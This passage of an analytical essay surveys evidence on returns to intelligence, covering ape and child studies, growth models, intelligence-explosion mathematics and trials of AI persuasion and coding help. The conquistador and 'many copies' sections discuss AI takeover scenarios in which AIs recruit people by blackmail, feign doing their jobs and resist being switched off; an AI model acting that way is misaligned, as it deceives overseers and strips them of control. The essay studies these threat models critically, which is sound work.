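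Returns to intelligence continue throughout the human range, but they are modest, and other factors matter more. Neither finding transfers easily to a superintelligence. Statisticians can correct for range restriction, but the standard correction assumes that the relationship stays linear outside the sample, which is the point in dispute. Everyone in these studies also had one body, about sixteen waking hours a day and a brain of roughly the same size.

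### Authority and trust

Patel traces power to authority and trust. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and a smarter rival can't simply take over that power. Patel also draws on the economist Garett Jones to compare individuals with nations. A person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a country's average IQ correlates strongly with its prosperity. Trevithick died poor, for example, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. The stronger national correlation may arise because cleverer societies save more and cooperate better.

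The national figures are less reliable than the individual ones. Schooling and good nutrition raise test scores, and rich countries have more of both, so some of the correlation must come from wealth raising IQ. Jones's general point, that much of the benefit of a clever person goes to other people, doesn't depend on the national figures.

Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay made two good replies. One was that intelligence can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Charisma, ambition and a taste for risk count too, but somebody with an IQ of 70 is very unlikely to become president. Patel's examples are also subject to range restriction, since everyone who competes for high office is already able enough to have a chance. The other, more important reply was that an AI could be a collective by itself. The strength of this reply depends on how human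 collectives became so powerful.

### Toddlers and chimpanzees

People who expect a superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful often compare humans with apes, which seems to show that greater intelligence can bring a very large advantage. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, yet their survival depends on what we decide to do with their forests.

In a 2007 study, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent of these right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. Other tests were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a pointing finger. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, and the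 apes about half that.

The researchers concluded that young humans are especially good at learning from others, not better at everything. This skill gives them access to whatever their society knows. Critics, including the primatologist Frans de Waal, objected that the comparison was unfair because humans tested all three species, so only the children were dealing with their own kind. This could explain part of the gap on the social tests, though it makes the apes' results on the physical tests more impressive.

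Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in the 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that humans dominate the planet because they accumulate knowledge over generations, and that individuals on their own aren't especially clever. His best evidence comes from lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The Yandruwandha made cakes from a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind it but skipped some of the steps that make it safe to eat, and they wasted away even though they ate plenty of it. John King, whom the Yandruwandha took in, was the only member of the party at the creek to survive.

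Burke and Wills had human brains and a strong reason to work out the recipe they lacked, but nobody could have done so in a few weeks.

*Limits to Learning* takes Henrich's idea much further, claiming that the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is "small to none". On this view, people copy almost everything clever they do, including counting, from others. The paper argues that a superintelligence would also depend on knowledge that can only be gathered slowly, through trial and error in the real world.

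Culture alone doesn't explain the gap between human and ape abilities, because something in the human brain makes culture possible. When researchers compared children and apes at different ages, the two were about level on physical tasks at two, but by four the children had pulled ahead while the apes had not improved. Apes raised in human culture don't absorb much of it either. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, so speech was a harsh test, but those taught sign language instead learned only a hundred or so signs and very little grammar.

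A small change in brains could have been enough to set humans apart from other apes. Suppose each generation invents one new skill and passes on a fixed share of its skills to its children. If children learn half of what their parents know, the society's stock levels off at 2 skills. If they learn nine-tenths, it levels off at 10, and if they learn 99 per cent, at 100. A species only slightly better at copying could therefore end up knowing far more. This would also explain why people with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for most of the past 300,000 years, since a large stock of skills takes many generations to build up.

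Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters are right that a modest difference between minds can have enormous consequences. But those consequences came from a jump in how well people copied skills, which may not be repeatable. Writing and printing have already reduced the loss of skills between generations to almost nothing, so in the model a better mind could only speed up progress by inventing more skills per generation. How much it could do that depends on how far reasoning can replace experiments. *Limits to Learning* asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or early access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably choose the papers, but cleverer people might write those papers sooner.

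### Cortés and his allies

In the 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, described three cases in which a small group beat a far larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the main ports of the Indian Ocean, within about a decade.

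Kokotajlo argues that one side can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. His examples, Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, were nowhere near that strong. They had somewhat better technology, more experience of this kind of conquest, and skill at playing local powers off against each other. If that was enough, an AI might not need an overwhelming lead either.

Historians have spent decades correcting the picture of a few hundred Spaniards defeating an empire. Matthew Restall, in his 2003 book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stresses how much of the fighting native allies did. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had been fighting for generations. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably have thought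 at the time that they were using Cortés to get rid of the Aztecs.

Smallpox, to which people in the Americas had no immunity, arrived in 1520. It killed much of the Aztec population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac within months of his taking power. An epidemic, probably also smallpox, reached the Incas before Pizarro did, and the emperor's death set off a civil war that had only just ended when the Spaniards arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease can't be the main explanation for the conquests, because it didn't help the Portuguese in Asia. But the Portuguese under Albuquerque took ports rather than empires, so that case also shows much less than the other two. Kokotajlo later said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that reading several history books hadn't changed his overall opinion.

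Cortés's reliance on local allies such as the Tlaxcalans is a stronger objection to explaining the conquest by guns and steel than to Kokotajlo's account, because winning allies is one way for a small group to beat a large one. Cortés gained control of an army a hundred times the size of his own, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the people who had supplied it. An AI that could win similar allies might not need an army of its own.

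The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo picked three victories, and plenty of similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Albuquerque failed to take Calicut and Aden. Even Cortés nearly failed in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed several hundred of his men. He recovered only because Tlaxcala gave him shelter. To find out how often small bands overthrow empires, someone would have to count all the attempts, and nobody has done this. The three cases do show that it can happen, which is all Kokotajlo needs to refute the simple model.

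Historical conquests are not direct evidence about intelligence. The Spaniards weren't cleverer than the Aztecs, but they had horses, steel, ships and reinforcements from across the Atlantic, all of which came from a civilisation that had been accumulating knowledge for thousands of years.

### One mind, many copies

Comparisons with gifted children, toddlers and conquistadors suggest that people get most of their power from other people, including earlier generations. This seems to support doubts that a lone superintelligence could overpower humanity, but an AI system needn't be alone, because its owner can run many fast copies that share what they learn without years of schooling. Even Chollet, who expects little room for improvement in intelligence itself, accepts that machines have advantages in speed and memory.

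Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He assumes an AI that is no smarter than a person but can do anything a person can do remotely. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same computers to run many copies. For example, if training takes $10^{30}$ operations and each copy needs $10^{14}$ per second, the computation used in training could run about 320 million copies for a year.

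Karnofsky estimates, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that several hundred million copies of the AI could run. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, which he thinks anyone would find alarming. The machines might therefore have the material advantage, which the humans had in the chess games at odds.

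The estimate depends heavily on how much computation each copy needs. If each one needed a hundred times more, there would be about three million copies, closer to the workforce of a large company than the population of a rival civilisation. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs all work together against people. He does this to separate what they could do from what they would want, but it means his conclusion doesn't cover a world where some AIs help people resist the others.

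A million copies are also less useful than a million different people at some tasks. If 100 people guess the weight of an ox and their mistakes are unrelated, their average is about ten times more accurate than a typical single guess. Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, averaging even a million guesses removes only about 30 per cent of the typical error. Shared errors matter for judgement, but much less for work that copies can divide up, such as reading a million papers or searching a million programs for security holes.

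The obvious way to stop the copies would be to switch off their computers. Karnofsky thinks the copies could avoid this by recruiting people, through money, blackmail or sincere promises, to rent property and servers in their own names. The copies might also pretend to still be doing their jobs. Patel's point about authority applies here, because people would own the buildings and power stations at the start. Cortés found allies quickly because the Aztecs had made enemies of their neighbours. The copies would need to find people with their own grievances, or people who didn't know whom they were working for.

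## Economic and growth models

Hundreds of millions of AI copies would be an enormous workforce, but extra workers help only if they have something to work with. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Economists call the gain from adding a bit more of one input, with everything else fixed, its marginal return. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) uses the air force example to explain *marginal returns to intelligence*, which are how much more someone achieves when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same.

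### Amodei's five limits

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and telling laboratory staff what to do. He lists five things that would still hold them back:

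- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and public fears slow down technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
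- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects the other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so over time as the geniuses find ways around them. He treats only physical laws as absolute limits. The geniuses might, for example, learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or help redesign clinical trials.

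His evidence comes mostly from biology, his former field. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new kind of microscope, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters, and many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

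CRISPR is a less clear case than Amodei suggests. Biologists noticed the unusual repeated stretches of DNA in 1987 but did not link them to immunity until about 2005, partly because they had to wait until databases held enough virus genomes for comparison.

Amodei also uses the five limits to argue that AI much smarter than his geniuses wouldn't achieve much more. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is true, but nobody can be confident that a way exists either, or know how long a very clever system would take to find it.

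### Water for Hyderabad and Dhaka

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks human constraints matter most. After hearing an engineer from an AI company predict that advanced AI would bring clean drinking water to cities in poor countries, he argued in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that people already know what a good water system looks like. But residents don't want higher bills, unionised workers fear for their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want the street dug up. In many cities, armed "water mafias" buy cheap water and resell it to the poor at extortionate prices.

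In a 2026 column for Persuasion, Francis Fukuyama divides solving a public problem into identifying it, developing a solution and implementing it. He thinks AI will help a lot with the first two steps and little with implementation, which takes trust and long negotiation. His examples are Hyderabad and Dhaka, whose water problems he has taught for a decade. Lenders have offered money for years, and residents could afford to pay more but don't trust their governments to spend the money honestly.

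Some of his supporting claims are weak. He writes that a language model can't message the people involved, but AI agents already send emails. He also says a superintelligent machine would have "no way" of overcoming the obstacles, but people have sometimes overcome them. When Ek Sonn Chan took over Phnom Penh's water authority in 1993, it was losing 72 per cent of its water to leaks and theft. By 2008 it was losing about 6 per cent. Ek Sonn Chan needed foreign money and the prime minister's support as well as skill, so the case doesn't show that cleverness alone is enough. It does show that political obstacles, unlike physical laws, can sometimes be overcome.

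Fukuyama adds that the planet can't supply the materials for an economy growing at 10 per cent a year, which would double in size every seven years. This argument is more convincing for concrete and farmland than for software or medicines, whose value can grow without much extra material. So the effect of cheap intelligence depends on how far intelligence can replace physical inputs.

### A production function with two inputs

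Economists have a standard formula for this. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use it to find out why computer scientists and economists disagree so much about AI. (They come from the two fields themselves.) They divide the economy into a physical part, which changes the world directly, and an intelligence part, which covers anything a person could do remotely. Total output is

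$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

- $P$ is the amount of physical input, such as trucks, classrooms and surgeons' hands.
- $I$ is the amount of intelligence input.
- $\tau$ is the weight on the physical input, between 0 and 1.
- $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$.

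Left and right shoes have an elasticity near zero, because a hundred extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity. The formula is called a constant-elasticity production function because $\sigma$ stays the same whatever the amounts of the inputs.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and physical input stays at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, $\rho$ is −1 and output is $1/(0.5 + 0.5/I)$, where $I$ is intelligence. Raising intelligence from 1 to 100 then raises output from 1 to about 1.98, and output approaches 2 as intelligence grows without limit.

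| Intelligence | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Output has a ceiling as intelligence grows only if the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs is below 1, a case Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. Two people could therefore agree about how capable AI will be and still disagree about whether it will double output or multiply it by thousands.

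The ceiling also depends on the weights. If physical input had a weight of only 10 per cent, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10. The ceiling also rises in proportion to physical input, so twice as many trucks and classrooms would double it. Kording and Marinescu mostly hold physical input fixed because it grows slowly compared with AI. The price of using AI for a given task halves roughly every six months, while the US stock of productive capital grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues instead that a burst of new technology would lead to explosive growth in industry too. If robots could build more robots quickly, the ceiling would also rise quickly.

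### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has directly measured the elasticity between physical and intelligence inputs, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. They use 0.6, which other economists estimated for capital and labour in US manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. In the example above, 0.6 would put the ceiling at 2.8. But factory labour is physical as well as mental, and the estimate comes from modest differences between factories, whereas the dispute is about what happens when one input grows a hundredfold.

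Kording and Marinescu also point out that computers became vastly cheaper over decades but never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth. AI's measured effects on whole economies have been modest so far too. A low elasticity would explain both, but so would companies being slow to reorganise around a new technology.

Estimates of research effort can depend more on the assumed elasticity of substitution between labour and other inputs than on the data. About 70 per cent of US research spending goes on labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* infers from this that research effort rises with cognitive labour to the power 0.7, so a hundred times as much cognitive labour gives 25 times the effort. This formula has an elasticity of 1. With the same 70 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times the labour gives only 3.3 times the effort, and more labour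 would add almost nothing.

A single year's budget can't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because any elasticity fits a 70 per cent share at the start, but the way the share changes as thinking gets cheaper can. If the elasticity is below 1, laboratories will spend a falling share of their money on thinking and a rising share on equipment and materials. If it is above 1, the reverse will happen.

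### Research as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar mathematics to research. He models a research project as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how much faster progress would be on the same budget if the machines improved. The speedup depends on how many tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how much a slow task holds up the rest.

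Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, roughly the non-labour share of research spending in rich countries, and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. If every project needed its tasks in fixed proportions, the laboratory would save that third and get 1.5 times as much done. At Jones's preferred value, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the laboratory can also shift from costly tasks toward free ones, and progress is 2.25 times as fast. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the others need microscopes and particle accelerators, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

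Taking over people's tasks makes a much bigger difference.

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Fastest possible progress, with infinitely capable machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times today's |
| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

Speeding up research tenfold requires machines to take over slightly more than half of what researchers do, however capable the machines are. If they take over 80 per cent, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly every task is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development. Growth across a whole economy is limited further because it depends heavily on the fields that advance slowest.

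Jones has better evidence for his elasticity than most. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor studied how the results of research teams depend on their members, across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Slow tasks were a bottleneck in every field, and the median field had an elasticity of about 0.5. But the study varied the people, not the machines, and people differ from one another far less than a superintelligence would differ from a person. As a rough check, Jones notes that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much.

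The most important assumption in Jones's model is that the list of tasks stays the same. Amodei's claim that intelligence finds ways round its limits implies that the list will change. In the model, an AI that designs perfect mouse experiments still has to wait for the results. If it discovered how to get the same answer from cells in a dish, mouse experiments would drop off the list, and the limit of 2.25 would no longer apply. How often that happens depends on biology and on how far reasoning can replace experiments, so the model can't predict it.

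Smaller gains would still matter. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years than they are today.

### When AI improves AI

In all these models somebody decides how intelligent the machines are and then works out the effect. Good's intelligence explosion has a loop, in which better machines build better machines. The usual equation for this is

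$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

where $A$ is the AI's capability, $t$ is time, $k$ sets the overall pace, and $r$ sets how strongly today's capability speeds up further improvement. If $r$ is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If $r$ is less than 1, growth is slower than that. If $r$ is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*.

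Suppose capability starts at 1 and $k$ is 0.5 a year.

| Time | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 7.4 | Infinite |

After a year, someone with a slightly inaccurate measure of capability couldn't tell the three apart.

Two opposing effects determine the value of $r$. Better AI provides more research labour, but ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose each doubling of AI's efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. The doublings then speed up if each one takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, and slow down if each takes three times as much.

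### Ord's result on cycle times

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI company has to design, train and test each model before that model can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than how much each generation improves.

Suppose a generation can never take less than a month. If each one were a thousand times as capable as the last, capability would grow by a factor of $10^{36}$ in a year, but it would still be finite, because only twelve generations fit into a year. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the AI would have to go through infinitely many generations by then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

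For a singularity to occur, the time between generations also has to shrink fast enough. Ord describes a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so a singularity arrives in year four. If the generations instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total would grow without limit. About 12,000 generations would fit into the first ten years, but no finite period would contain infinitely many. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the improvements to add up to an infinite one, so larger improvements per generation can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

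Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. Some steps in AI development, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they are a small part of the process. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over from human researchers, followed by very fast exponential growth and eventually a plateau.

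Ruling out infinite growth isn't very reassuring. Ord points out that if AI made research only ten times faster, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against a runaway loop. He says that predicting sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He also warns against simply extending past trends, citing a 1960 model that fitted earlier population growth well but predicted an infinite population in 2026.

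That example partly supports the other side, since it suggests that accelerating growth can last a very long time. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that the human population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the past million years. The acceleration then stopped within a few decades, for reasons the equation didn't include.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

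Ideas get harder to find, which the growth equation already allows for, but a self-improvement loop can still accelerate if research labour grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's figures for chips suggest that it could. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while Moore's law gives about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. An AI workforce that doubled whenever chips did would easily have kept up. The comparison leaves out the factories, which cost billions of dollars each, and physical limits, which Thorstad also cites. Some parts of a chip's transistors are only about ten atoms across.

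His objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer. Speeding up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit makes the whole program at most ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. In AI research, the obvious candidate for the bottleneck is computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. In one version of the model, the two were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. In a version that accounted for the most important experiments getting larger, the elasticity of substitution was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. The data were too limited to settle the question.

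Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced only steady gains in results. Transistor counts rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Ord in effect replies that this depends on the units. An Elo rating is logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same programs' odds of winning have grown exponentially. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for intelligence. Changing the scale this way doesn't create or remove a singularity, though, since the logarithm of an infinite number is still infinite.

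Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and think the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right, since Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a much shorter burst of growth could still leave governments years behind.

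Their mathematical argument assumes that doubling computing power doubles the number of useful AI researchers. A critic in the online discussion replied that copies of an AI researcher share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the copies would start out identical, but said they could learn different things. Kirk-Giannini also pointed out that a company hiring thousands of different people soon runs out of excellent ones.

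Ord points out that most of these models measure how efficiently AI does research but not how capable it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses this gap by giving technological progress two effects. Progress lets each chip do more research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, the share that matters most in Jones's model. Each effect has its own parameter, so there are now two numbers to measure.

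### Where the growth stops

Ord lists several things that could end an intelligence explosion:

- Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and can lose an unbalanced game.
- The solar system has only one star to supply energy.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm.
- The training data may lack information about some skills, especially ones that people can't put into words.
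- The first AI in the loop may have flaws that stop it from improving very far.

He warns against assuming that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence, because any of the other limits could stop it much sooner. Two explosions might stop at different levels.

Ord also warns that a measure of AI can reach infinity while the AI remains limited. For example, if a system becomes perfectly reliable at the tasks being tested, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite, but it may still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea. The same is true of time horizons, a widely used measure of the longest tasks that AI can complete.

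A small change makes the growth equation level off. For exponential growth, it becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^{2}}{K}$$

and capability rises towards $K$ and stays there. The modeller chooses $K$. Measuring the early part of the curve doesn't help much, because the brake is so weak at first. Suppose AI starts at 1 and has reached 10. A curve that will level off at 1,000 is then growing only about 1 per cent more slowly than one that will level off at a million, and no existing measure of AI's capability is precise enough to detect the difference.

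## Controlled trials of what AI assistance changes

Economic models depend on how much AI helps with each kind of work, and modellers mostly have to assume the answer. Researchers can measure this effect with a *randomised controlled trial*. They decide by chance who gets AI, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck should come from the AI. Trials have covered persuasion, software, laboratory work and teaching. They measure outcomes, such as whether a programmer finished sooner.

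### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. Each person rated a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

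Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points, so a model trained with a hundred times as much computation as the best models of the time would gain about 3.2 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different final training, differed by 3.5 points. In an earlier experiment with single written messages, some of the same researchers also found sharply diminishing returns, with the largest models only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

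Persuasion technique made more difference than model size. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the average shift in opinion from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Information about the individual added less than half a point, although many people fear it would let AI exploit each person's weaknesses. A small, freely available model went from about 6 points to 9 when a second program picked the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, which made it as persuasive as one version of the far larger GPT-4o.

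Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments compared models with one another. Comparisons between models and people can easily be unfair. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four models shifted opinions on immigration more than a human advocate did. But the advocate appeared in a video lasting at most a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words and could reply to participants.

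Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave human persuaders a much better chance. Across four experiments, they put about 6,900 people into live text chats with an AI or a human, without telling them which. Some of the human persuaders had qualified through a tournament with more than 1,100 entrants. Others were professional fundraisers or elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, most of them spent eight hours studying it and then tried again.

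| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

(The shift is relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.)

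The researchers estimated that none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the average AI. The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

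Across all the groups, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 added about four points, so on the same trend another tripling, to more than 100, would add about four more, assuming people read them all. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

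When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their self-interest. The experiments on opinions don't test this prediction directly, because people give up nothing by changing their minds about a government policy.

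In the closest test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 18.1). When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

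If the prediction meant that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, it was wrong, at least for text chats with strangers. The AI had about twice the fundraisers' effect on opinions and three times their effect on donations.

The narrower prediction, about self-interest, is still open, because giving 20 pence to a children's charity barely goes against a person's interest. Persuading an employee to hand over a password or a pensioner to give up their savings would be a better test. People may resist much harder when they have more to lose, and a persuader may need months to win their trust. Ethics committees are unlikely to approve a trial that seriously harms participants, so better evidence may have to come from simulated scams or records of real ones.

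The participants were also paid and had agreed to chat, and the typical conversation about politics lasted 14 minutes. A superintelligence that wanted help from an engineer at a power station would first have to get the engineer to keep reading. It might also have to compete with people the engineer already knows and trusts, and the experiments included no such persuaders.

### Developers who thought they were faster

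In the persuasion trials, the AI did all the persuading itself. Most other trials study people who use AI as a tool, and the results have been less favorable.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on large public software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 per cent.

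The programmers knew their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, far better than the AI did. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed up people who are starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code. The difference between the programmers' impressions and their measured times matters beyond this trial, because many claims about AI's benefits rely on people's own estimates of the time it saves them.

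METR, the AI evaluation organisation that ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The best estimates were more favourable to AI than in the first trial, but both intervals include no effect.

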